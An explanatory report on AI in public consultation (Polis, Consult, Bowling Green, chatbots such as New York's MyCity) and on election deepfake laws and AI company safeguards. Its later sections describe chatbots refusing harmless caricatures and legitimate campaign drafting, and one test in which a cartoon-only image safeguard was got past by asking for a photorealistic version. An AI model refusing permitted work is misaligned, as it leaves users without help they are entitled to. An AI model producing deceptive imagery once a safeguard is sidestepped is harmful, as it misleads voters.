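Governments get more opinions from residents than their staff can read. The British government runs around 600 public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses, according to Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). Officials or hired consultants often spend months sorting them by hand. Enríquez and colleagues point out that many comments repeat one another, which makes the useful points hard to find. AI can sort the responses in hours, and chatbots can answer citizens' questions to public bodies. There is good evidence that this saves work, but far less evidence that it changes government decisions.

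### From thousands of comments to a summary

If a county asks residents to write letters about how it should handle growth, somebody has to read them all. On Polis, an open-source platform used by governments in Taiwan, Finland and elsewhere, residents instead submit statements of up to 140 characters, such as "We need sidewalks near every school." Other residents see these one at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass.

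Polis puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most and uses them to place everyone on a flat map, with people who vote alike close together. K-means clustering then divides the map into groups. It assigns each person to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the middle of its members, and repeats. The process doesn't require an LLM or information about people's party, age or neighbourhood.

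The program then looks for statements that every group supports. An LLM can sort the statements into topics, name the topics and summarise where people agree and disagree. Someone still has to check the summary against the original statements and votes, because the LLM may leave out a point or overstate the agreement.

### A score that rewards agreement across groups

If Polis only counted votes, the largest group could win every time. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes the score that Polis uses to prevent this. For each group, the program estimates how likely a random member is to agree with a statement, then multiplies the estimates:

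score = (A₁ + 1)/(V₁ + 2) × (A₂ + 1)/(V₂ + 2) × …

Here A₁ is the number of people in group 1 who agreed, and V₁ is the number who voted. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when a statement has no votes, and keep a few early votes from producing an extreme result.

| Statement | Larger group | Smaller group | Total support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 100 | 30 of 50 | 110 of 150 (73%) | 81/102 × 31/52 ≈ 0.47 |
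| B | 100 of 100 | 12 of 50 | 112 of 150 (75%) | 101/102 × 13/52 ≈ 0.25 |

Statement B has slightly more supporters, but A scores nearly twice as high because most people in both groups back it.

The score depends heavily on how the software groups people. If it splits the 50 people into two groups of 25 and puts 25 of A's 30 supporters in the same group, A's score falls from 0.47 to 0.17, even though nobody has changed their vote.

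In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis conversations and, where possible, recalculated the number of groups from the final votes. In 42 of 112 conversations, the result differed from the number Polis had reported. Polis starts each calculation from the previous one, so the groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. It also always looks for two to five groups, so it can report a division even where people hardly disagree.

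Participants also see only some of the statements. In conversations where new statements kept coming, the typical participant voted on 15% of those available. Polis's formula for choosing the next statement favours those that people have agreed with. After ten votes each, a statement that everyone supported is 121 times as likely to be shown next as an otherwise similar one that everyone opposed. This spares people from voting on unpopular ideas, but it may also make a community look more united than it is. Gelauff found that a programming error had switched off this preference between March 2025 and July 2026, so results from different years are not strictly comparable.

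Gelauff advises organisers to run their own analysis once voting ends. They could also try several ways of grouping people and report only the agreements that appear in all of them.

### Bowling Green, Kentucky

The best-known American use of these methods took place in Warren County, Kentucky, which includes Bowling Green. For a month in early 2025, Google's Jigsaw unit and a local consultancy used Polis to ask residents about the county's next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people submitted 3,940 ideas and voted more than a million times, according to Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age*. Sensemaker, a Jigsaw tool running on Google's Gemini, then grouped the ideas by theme, measured agreement on each and produced a public report within minutes, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8,000 residents' ideas*.

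About 5% of the county's roughly 150,000 people took part. News reports put participation at one in ten Bowling Green residents, but the exercise covered the whole county. Far more people took part than attend a typical town hall, which Doug Gorman, who leads the county government, told PBS might draw 23 people, 20 of them unhappy. People at a town hall can answer one another, though, while participants in Bowling Green mostly voted. The average participant voted on only about 3% of the ideas.

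Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning* reports that local leaders surveyed about the project estimated that AI saved the county 28 work days on average. Those leaders were involved in the project, and Jigsaw, which made the tool, ran the survey.

MIT Technology Review's *A small US city experiments with AI* (2025) said the real test would be whether the government acted on the results. A year later, volunteers presented the county with nine priorities in BG 2050's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026). One includes developing the riverfront, an idea that had received over 80% positive feedback, according to Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*. However, about 100 volunteers had combined the public's votes with their own ideas, and some had been discussing the county's future since 2023, so the riverfront might have made the list without the vote.

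Other priorities are harder to connect to the votes. The first, telling a consistent story about the region, seems to come more from the volunteers' storytelling group than from the public. In a separate analysis of the same votes, BG 2050 (2026) found overwhelming support for more sidewalks and safer crossings, and a generally negative view of branding the city as an "AI capital".

That analysis sorts the results under the headings of the county's 2027 comprehensive plan, which will guide zoning and public investment. It also separates ideas that all groups liked or disliked from those that divided them, so planners can see which ideas need more discussion. The plan may eventually reflect the votes, but no zoning or spending decision can yet be traced to them.

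### California and Taiwan

California's state government began its Engaged California programme with people affected by the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. They made 2,500 comments over six months, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2026). George and Klaus report that the programme collected the views on a platform called Ethelo and used Claude and other AI tools to help make sense of them.

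The resulting action plan was meant to "inform and guide" officials, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild*. The office's *Legislative report 2025* (2025) goes further and credits the programme with helping to shape the recovery. It mentions a support package that waived or deferred fees, such as permit fees, which can exceed $20,000 per household. But a government might well offer fee relief after any large fire, so crediting the participants would require knowing what officials had planned before hearing from them.

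In a second round, more than 1,400 state employees contributed over 2,600 ideas for making government more efficient. The governor's office says the state is already carrying out some of them, but it names broad areas such as technology modernisation rather than specific changes. Employees' suggestions may be easier to act on than fire survivors', since many concern procedures that an agency can change without new money or a new law.

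Public input was more closely connected to policy in Taiwan. In a consultation on how to regulate Uber, the software Polis showed that people who disagreed about the company still agreed on points such as insurance for passengers. The government's later rules reflected several of these points. However, the process also included other tools and talks with the affected companies and drivers, so the outcome does not show how much Polis contributed.

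In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry also brought together 447 citizens to discuss online scams in small groups on the Stanford platform described earlier. That July, parliament passed a law requiring online platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements, as participants had recommended. The ministry wanted stronger rules too, which may be why it acted so quickly. Even so, the participants had a specific question and officials were ready to legislate on the answer, whereas Bowling Green's residents had been asked about everything from buses to the arts.

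### How the British government checks its AI

People often answer government consultations in several paragraphs of text, which software can't count like votes. Consult, a tool built by the British government's Incubator for AI, sorts these answers by theme. It proposes a list of themes for each question, officials edit the list, and an LLM labels each response with the themes that apply. A dashboard then shows how often each theme came up and lets officials read the original responses.

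The tool's first live test was a Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Staff also reviewed all 2,000 responses themselves, according to PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025).

Evaluators measure agreement with a figure called F1, which combines the share of a reviewer's themes that the AI found with the share of the AI's themes that the reviewer accepted. If a reviewer labels a response with themes A and C, and Consult finds only A, those shares are 0.5 and 1. F1 is their harmonic mean:

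F1 = 2 / (1/0.5 + 1/1) = 0.67

*Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (French, Ryall and colleagues, 2026) found that the average in Scotland was 0.76 and that Consult ranked themes by frequency in nearly the same order as the reviewers did.

A much larger test in 2025 used a consultation on health and disability benefits. Reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged in 73% of responses, with an average F1 score of 0.816. Two people reviewing the same responses gave identical labels 65% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.710. The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult performs at least as well as people do.

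This comparison favours Consult, because the reviewers saw its labels before choosing their own. A busy reviewer may accept a label they would not have chosen, and the median review took only 19 seconds. Even careful reviewers would tend to agree with Consult more than with each other. If two reviewers each independently changed Consult's labels on one response in five, each would keep its labels on 80% of responses, but both would keep them on only 64%.

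The Department for Transport used a stronger design to evaluate its own tool, which it developed with the Alan Turing Institute. *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* compared the tool's work with analyses by people who had not seen its output, and also tested it in a live consultation. The department found the tool accurate. By April 2026 it had rolled the tool out and was processing responses in hours instead of months, according to *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (Horton, 2026). The department estimates savings of up to £4 million a year, mainly in staff time, Highways Magazine reports.

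The savings may be smaller when officials need detail. For a call for evidence with 800 responses, the Incubator for AI found that its software identified themes faster, but staff still had to read every response to write the full report. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* says the team can't take on new consultations for now and plans to roll Consult out more widely in 2027.

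### Tools in parliaments

Parliaments deal with similar volumes of text. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has a set of AI tools called Ulysses, which can sort citizens' comments on bills. In 2025 Italy's Chamber of Deputies presented generative AI tools that answer citizens' questions about their deputies, help people search legislation and help members draft amendments.

A plain summary could help people who would never read a 200-page bill, but it could also mislead them, for example by leaving out an exception for small businesses. A parliament could test such a tool by giving some people the AI summary and others the official one, then asking both groups what the bill would do. Neither chamber seems to have published such a test or shown that comments sorted by AI led to an amendment.

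### Chatbots that answer for public bodies

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners with local rules. In March 2024 The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, found that the chatbot was telling them to break the law. It said that landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, all of which are illegal in New York.

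The chatbot made these errors even though it retrieved information from the city's own business pages. The city added stronger warnings but left the chatbot online. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down, calling it unusable and a waste of money.

Errors on a government website can do more harm than the same errors elsewhere because people reasonably treat its answers as official. A disclaimer on a city's chatbot protects the city more than its users. A shopkeeper who turns to the chatbot because the rules are hard to understand still has to check them.

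Britain's Government Digital Service moved more cautiously with GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions using the government's website. In an early pilot, nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, but the team judged them not accurate enough for a government site and continued testing with limited groups. Both findings can be true because a user who does not know the rules can find a wrong answer useful.

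Before launch and after every update, a public body could test its chatbot on several hundred real questions whose answers its lawyers have checked. Reporters found serious errors in New York's chatbot by asking ordinary questions, so even a modest test would probably have caught them. A public body could also send questions with legal consequences to staff.

Few people seem to have noticed benefits from government AI so far. In the 2025 survey of Californians that George and Klaus describe, 4% said AI had significantly improved their access to public services, while 37% did not know whether it had made a difference.

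### Points that summaries leave out

The most useful comment in a consultation may come from only one person, such as a wheelchair user who notices that a new bus stop has no ramp. Summaries tend to leave out such comments because they describe what most people said.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured this loss in summaries written by 18 LLMs. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two of its questions, about tariffs and how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. A separate model, trained on people's ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

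Opinions from people who saw themselves as a minority scored up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on the other question. Randomly chosen sets of opinions differed by at most 0.002, so group size alone does not explain the gap. A gap of 0.08 is about as large as the overall difference between the best and worst of the 18 LLMs. However, the scoring model agrees only moderately with human raters, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

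The British evaluation would probably not detect this problem. When the Incubator for AI checked whether Consult ranked themes correctly, it excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, because small errors can greatly change the rank of a rare theme. In a consultation with 5,000 responses, that would exclude a point made by 200 people. Reviewers also added almost three times as many labels as they removed, which suggests that Consult more often leaves out points that people made than includes ones they didn't. The evaluation did find that Consult worked equally well for people with and without disabilities, which was useful to check given the subject.

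Software can flag unusual comments for a person to read, but one filter won't find them all. In the study that tested 18 LLMs, researchers also used a program to pick out opinions with rare content, and summaries represented these less well too. But these rare opinions overlapped by less than 10% with the opinions of people who felt they were in the minority. Someone can feel alone with a common view, or hold a rare one without knowing it. Officials could therefore read the flagged comments and a random sample of the rest, and publish the rare points separately instead of ranking them.

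### Absent residents and invented ones

Even a perfect summary of public comments leaves out everyone who did not comment. People with spare time, confidence and strong opinions are more likely to take part, and an online platform may attract a different but still unrepresentative group of them. Organisers can instead invite people at random. PBS's *What Could BG Be goes nationwide* reports that, after Bowling Green, a national project called We the People used the same platform with around 2,500 Americans. A pollster says he chose them at random to match the population by age, race, party and other characteristics. Random invitations reduce self-selection but do not remove it, because people can decline.

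Some public comments may come from people who do not exist. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of them under invented names. Faking comments on this scale did not require generative AI, but repeated wording helped investigators recognise many of the fakes. An LLM can remove that clue by wording every comment differently.

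Early experiments showed that AI-written messages to government could pass as human. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, submitted 1,001 comments written by an early language model to a federal consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments received, and people in a follow-up test could not tell them from human ones. Weiss then told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments. In a 2020 experiment, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to American state legislators, some written by students and others by GPT-3. Legislators replied to the AI's emails only about 2 percentage points less often than to the students'.

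In 2025 more than 20,000 comments opposing limits on gas appliances reached an air-quality agency in Southern California through a campaign platform that uses AI. Staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written the comments. The agency's board rejected the limits by a narrow vote. The comments may have contributed, but industry groups had also lobbied against the limits.

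Software that sorts comments accurately does not stop AI-written comments from distorting a consultation, and may even hide the distortion. Suppose 600 of 2,000 responses mention cost and 500 mention safety. A lobbyist then adds 200 AI-written comments about safety, which moves safety to the top with 700. The software's F1 score stays high because it labels every comment correctly. The Incubator for AI describes the ranking of themes as the key driver of policy recommendations, so a lobbyist would most want to change that ranking.

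It makes more sense to check who sent a comment than to block all AI-written text. AI detectors make mistakes, and someone who struggles with written English may use a chatbot to express a real opinion. An agency can ask a random sample of senders to confirm their comments, as the Californian agency did, or require everyone to log in with a verified identity. But verification also discourages some real people from commenting. Polis avoids it to make taking part easy, and tells participants apart mainly by cookies, so a person who clears them can vote again.

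Officials can also stop treating the number of comments as a measure of support. They can judge each distinct argument on its merits, so that repeated copies add no weight, and use a random survey to find out how many people agree with each argument.

### When officials collect views and do nothing

Even an accurate summary of real residents' opinions has no effect if the decision is already made. According to its official record, the British tool, DSIT's *Consult*, makes no policy decisions. This is a sensible safeguard, but it leaves ministers free to ignore even a good summary. The most disputed issue during the 2025 benefits consultation was the government's plan to tighten the rules for PIP, a disability benefit. That July, nearly two months before the evaluation of Consult appeared, the government dropped the change after a revolt by its own MPs that did not depend on AI.

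AI could make empty consultations more common, because an agency that can easily process 100,000 comments has less reason to ask for them only when it intends to listen. But officials with a dashboard summarizing the comments can no longer plausibly say they missed a widely shared objection because they had no time to read them.

Public bodies could state beforehand which decisions are still open, then publish what they changed in response to each main finding or why they rejected it. A California bill, AB 2103, proposed part of this for Engaged California. According to the California Legislature, the bill would require the state to report who took part in each deliberation, what they recommended and what had happened to the previous year's recommendations.

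Follow-up reports still can't show whether officials would have made the same decision anyway. A government could test this by having officials record their preferred option before a consultation opens, then comparing it with the final decision. Over a few dozen consultations, this would show how often officials changed course after a consultation, and whether they did so more often when AI had summarised the responses.

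## Laws and company rules on AI in political speech

Governments that use AI to read citizens' comments also restrict how citizens and campaigns may use it. By August 2026, 29 American states had election deepfake laws in effect, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). AI companies had also added their own rules. These laws and company rules differ in which harms they target and which other uses of AI they may restrict.

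| Rule | Harm it targets | Useful activity it may also catch |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on deceptive fakes near an election | Late forgeries that nobody has time to correct | Satire and, in the strictest versions, a candidate's own avatar |
| Required labels | Viewers mistaking AI media for real footage | Dubbed translations and authorised voice clones |
| Limits on AI voices in automated calls | Fake calls that keep people from voting | Honest calls in a voter's own language |
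| Right to sue | Use of a person's face or voice without consent | Satire that its target dislikes |
| Refusals by AI companies | Cheap mass production of fakes and propaganda | Voter information and small campaigns' drafting |

### American law

Most of the state laws require a label. Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set period before an election, and Maryland bans them all year. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also lists Oregon among the states where a disclaimer does not make a deceptive fake legal. Laws with a time limit usually cover the 90 days before the vote. Many laws apply only to media meant to harm a candidate, as FiftyPlusOne notes, so a flattering fake may need no label.

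Enforcement also varies by state. In most states, the candidate shown in a deepfake can sue whoever paid for it, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. In Maryland, only the state can take legal action. Montana and Virginia let people sue over an AI imitation much as they would over a copied trademark. A rule based on consent lets politicians clone their own voices, as Jennifer Wexton did, but it can also let them block jokes about themselves.

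Congress has passed no law on election deepfakes, and the Federal Election Commission decided in 2024 not to write new rules for AI ads. Gueorguieva and colleagues report that a bill Representative Shontel Brown proposed in October 2026 would require a disclaimer or an "AI" symbol on simulated video or audio of candidates. The Trump administration and some Republicans in Congress have tried to override state AI laws, according to Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*.

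Telephone calls are the main exception to the lack of federal rules. In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on artificial voices cover AI voices. Callers generally need a person's consent before using an AI voice in a call to their mobile phone. The commission fined the consultant behind the Biden call $6 million, although a New Hampshire jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. Because the rule depends on consent, nobody has to decide whether a call is deceptive or satirical. But it also covers AI callers that don't deceive anyone, like Ashley, which Shamaine Daniels used in Pennsylvania, and an unknown candidate will struggle to get consent from thousands of people.

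### Satire in court

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a mock campaign ad in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such a video should be illegal. That September he signed AB 2839, which banned materially deceptive election media from 120 days before an election and, in some cases, until 60 days after it. The law allowed satire only if it carried a label in letters at least as large as any other text on the screen. Kohls sued immediately after Newsom signed it.

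In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024. He accepted that deepfakes pose risks but called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". It punished content likely to hurt a candidate's prospects, without proof of harm, although people could already sue for defamation. He also objected to the compelled label, which would have filled the screen of Kohls's video and obscured the joke.

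Mendez struck the law down in August 2025. He also struck down AB 2655, which required large platforms to block deceptive election content, because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A court has since blocked Hawaii's law on free-speech grounds.

These rulings do not bar every label. A separate California law requires political committees to state that an ad was "generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. A short notice on a campaign's own ad interferes much less with its message than a screen full of text does with a parody.

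A label law can also fail in court if it singles out criticism. Montana's law required disclaimers on negative ads with AI content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). A political committee sent out flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and the state began to investigate. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, a federal court held in September 2026 that the law discriminated by viewpoint. The court agreed that protecting elections was a compelling aim but found the law broader than that aim required. Its order protects only the committee and its treasurer, so the state could still enforce the law against others.

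Exempting satire creates another problem, because a forger can call anything satire. Ken Paxton's ad used AI footage of John Cornyn dancing with a Democrat, and small text at the end called it satire. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that many people scroll too quickly to notice that a parody is not real. Courts usually ask what a reasonable viewer would believe, so a parody can be protected even if it fools inattentive voters.

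### Whether state laws change campaigns

Gueorguieva and colleagues compared candidates who ran after their state's law took effect with candidates who ran there earlier or in other states in the same year. Across all offices, they found no clear difference in how much AI-made content the campaigns produced. Candidates for federal office used slightly less of it under a state law, but the researchers warn that this does not show the law was the cause.

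The study counted all detectable AI text and images, but most of the laws cover only deceptive media. A law could therefore stop every deceptive deepfake in a state and barely change the result. The result suggests that the laws have not discouraged campaigns from ordinary uses of AI, which is some evidence against a broad chilling effect.

Compliance with label rules is hard to judge. Most known AI ads in the midterms had no disclaimer, but many may not have needed one where and when they ran. States also often lack the resources to enforce their laws, according to a Washington Post investigation excerpted in *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (EditorDavid, 2026).

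### Europe and South Korea

The European Union relies on labels instead of bans. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has required companies to ensure that users know when they are talking to a chatbot, unless this is obvious. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose them, and companies must mark their AI systems' output so that software can detect it. Companies whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add these marks, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

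The Act is more lenient toward satire than California's law was. An obviously satirical or artistic work needs only a disclosure that does not spoil it. Systems that do not substantially change the meaning of a user's input are exempt from the marking duty, and this exemption probably covers faithful translation. The disclosure duty does not apply to people acting privately, so many of the anonymous users who might spread a forgery are exempt.

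A separate EU regulation, meant to make political advertising more transparent, has applied in full since October 2025, whether or not an ad uses AI. Ads must name their sponsor and the election they concern, and campaigns may target people online only with data they have explicitly agreed to provide for political advertising. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU in response, which deprived small parties of a cheap way to reach voters.

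South Korea went much further with a law that took effect in January 2024. It banned realistic AI-made video, images and audio in election campaigning during the last 90 days before a vote, with penalties of up to seven years in prison. It made no exception for labelled media or for candidates who agree to the use of their likeness. Yoon Suk Yeol's winning campaign in the 2022 presidential race had used an avatar of him to answer voters' questions. The new law would have made that avatar illegal in the last 90 days of the campaign. It would also have barred a candidate with a speech disability from using a voice clone to address voters during that period.

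A ban this broad is easy to understand and leaves forgers few excuses. But it treats an avatar that a candidate uses honestly the same as a fabricated confession, and it does not cover cheapfakes made without AI.

### What labels do to belief

Experiments suggest that labels achieve only part of what legislators want. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, 1,354 people from the United States and the EU judged 24 social media posts. Half the posts were true, and half had AI-made images while the rest had human-made ones. Some participants saw labels on the AI images, and others saw no labels.

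People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the images had labels and 82.1% when they did not. But people who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They seem to have read "AI-generated" as "false" and a missing label as "true", which is especially risky when most election falsehoods are cheapfakes, made without AI. The researchers avoided clearly partisan posts, so strong political loyalties might change the result.

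*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found a similar penalty among 3,861 people, who judged a news article about a proposed policy less accurate if it carried an AI label. But in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 1,601 Americans, AI-written policy messages changed people's views about as much with a label as without one. Labels may therefore be more useful against fabricated evidence than against AI-written arguments, which readers can assess without knowing who wrote them.

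The wording of a label matters too. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research comparing labels that say how content was made with labels that warn it may mislead. Both lowered belief in misleading posts, but only the warnings were well suited to discouraging people from sharing them. Warnings are harder to apply because someone has to decide that a post is misleading, whereas a campaign knows whether it used AI.

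### What labels do to candidates

A label can also hurt the candidate who complies with the law. In 2024 researchers at New York University showed more than 1,000 people ads by fictional candidates. According to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*, participants rated candidates less trustworthy and less appealing when their ads had AI disclaimers. They rated the target of an attack ad as more trustworthy than the attacker. A label can therefore hurt candidates who use AI harmlessly as well as those who use it in deceptive attacks, for whom the penalty would be fair.

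The political consultants' foundation tested this with two versions of a mock ad for a mayoral candidate. One used AI for the candidate's voice and facial expressions, and the other used no AI. Viewers saw each version with or without a disclaimer. The disclaimer raised mistrust even on the ad made without AI, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. The consultants have an interest in lighter rules, but the result is consistent with the university study.

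Many viewers missed the disclaimer when it was in small type, but larger type reduced trust in the candidate more. The Republican video of James Talarico in March 2026 had a faint "AI GENERATED" notice in one corner for most of its 85 seconds. Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images, told CNN that he did not notice it the first time he watched. A campaign that wants to deceive will choose the faintest notice the law allows, while a campaign that clearly discloses that it used AI to dub its candidate into Spanish may lose trust for doing so.

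Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring labels only on realistic scenes that never happened. But voters might not welcome this, because participants from both parties in the New York University study preferred disclaimers on any ad that used AI, even harmlessly.

### What AI companies refuse

Unlike courts, AI companies can refuse a request before a fake exists. OpenAI (2024) estimates that in the month before the 2024 presidential election, ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of President Biden and the major candidates. These refusals also blocked harmless caricatures, and OpenAI relaxed its rules on images of public figures in 2025.

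For the midterms, OpenAI has ChatGPT draw cartoons instead of realistic scenes of election interference. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that cartoons leave room for commentary but are less useful as false evidence. The safeguard was inconsistent. In *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, Pearl (2026) describes asking for a picture of a man dumping ballots and getting a cartoon, then asking for a photorealistic version and getting that too. ChatGPT refused when a CNET reporter tried the same approach with a different scene.

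Safeguards for images of candidates still had gaps. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new image generator produced images that spread false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of tests.

OpenAI's rules on campaign text are stricter than most state laws. They forbid using its products to create or distribute "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. They allow internal briefings, translation and everyday writing. Even so, 39 congressional candidates reported paying for an OpenAI subscription, and two said in their filings that they had used it for advertising. The Post found that ChatGPT would write a fundraising email for a named candidate and then refuse the same request later that day. Eric Wilson, a Republican consultant, objects that a campaign may use ChatGPT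 to develop a childcare policy but not to write a post promoting it.

The limit makes mass propaganda a little harder, but it probably hurts small campaigns the most, since larger ones can pay writers or run an open model. A rule based on volume or deception would still let a school-board candidate draft one leaflet with AI.

Companies can measure how often a chatbot helps with harmful election requests and how often it refuses legitimate ones. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones, such as writing campaign material. The legitimate requests are needed because a chatbot could pass a test of only harmful ones by refusing everything. Two Claude models responded appropriately 100% and 99.8% of the time. In longer simulated influence operations, they did so 94% and 90% of the time. Anthropic ran these tests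 itself.

Other companies said much less. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Meta's election statement did not cover safeguards for its own chatbot, and that xAI had no clear election policy.

### Refusing election questions or answering them

Companies differ in how their AI products handle election questions. A chatbot that declines them all avoids giving wrong dates but doesn't help voters. Bernard found that Google's default search left out AI answers about elections while its Gemini chatbot gave them. Claude answers and also shows a banner linking to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting guide. ChatGPT goes further by displaying registration and polling information that Democracy Works, the non-profit behind TurboVote, compiles with election officials.

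Suppose 1,000 voters ask a chatbot for their registration deadline. If it gets 3% of such answers wrong, it misleads 30 of them. If it instead refuses and links to the official site, and one in ten voters never opens the link, 100 go without the answer. Some of those 100 will ask elsewhere, and a wrong date may do more harm than none, so the better choice depends on the error rate. Displaying official data in the answer avoids most of both problems.

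Official data helps less with questions about candidates' positions, because no neutral office keeps a record of them. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides in which leading chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%. A chatbot with that error rate should send people to sources instead of writing the guide. But refusing all political questions would deny voters the comparisons and explanations that worked well in experiments with checked documents. OpenAI and Anthropic count refusals to discuss political topics as a fault in their tests for bias.

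### How strict the rules should be

Supporters of strict rules have a good argument that a fine imposed months after an election cannot undo the effect of a fake released just before the vote. Public Citizen's *Tracker* also warns about such late fakes. Supporters can add that the calm of 2024 proves little, because researchers lack the data for firm conclusions, according to Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta's *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* (2025).

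Critics reply that legislators have restricted speech to prevent a harm nobody has measured. Public support doesn't show that the laws are needed, since alarming news about AI makes people more willing to halt it altogether. Many of the laws also target the use of AI more than deception, so they miss a real video with a false caption but may cover a parody. The officials who write and enforce them are often politicians themselves, as Newsom's reaction to Kohls's video showed. The rules also constrain identifiable campaigns far more than foreign operators, such as those behind Dark Clark, who are unlikely to add a label or answer a lawsuit.

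The case for banning false voting instructions is much stronger, because they can keep people from voting and have no value as political argument. A ruling quoted by MultiState (2025) similarly distinguishes speech that "actually causes voter interference, coercion, or intimidation". Such a ban could cover any medium, including plain text messages, without affecting satire, translation or authorised clones.

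For fakes about a candidate's character, the evidence supports lighter rules, such as a readable notice on realistic invented scenes in paid ads. Even a strict ban would do little about a fake that appears the night before a vote, because courts can rarely act that quickly. Maryland's law also gives election officials a defined role in responding to credible fakes, according to Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms*. An election office can publish a correction within the hour, with or without a ban.
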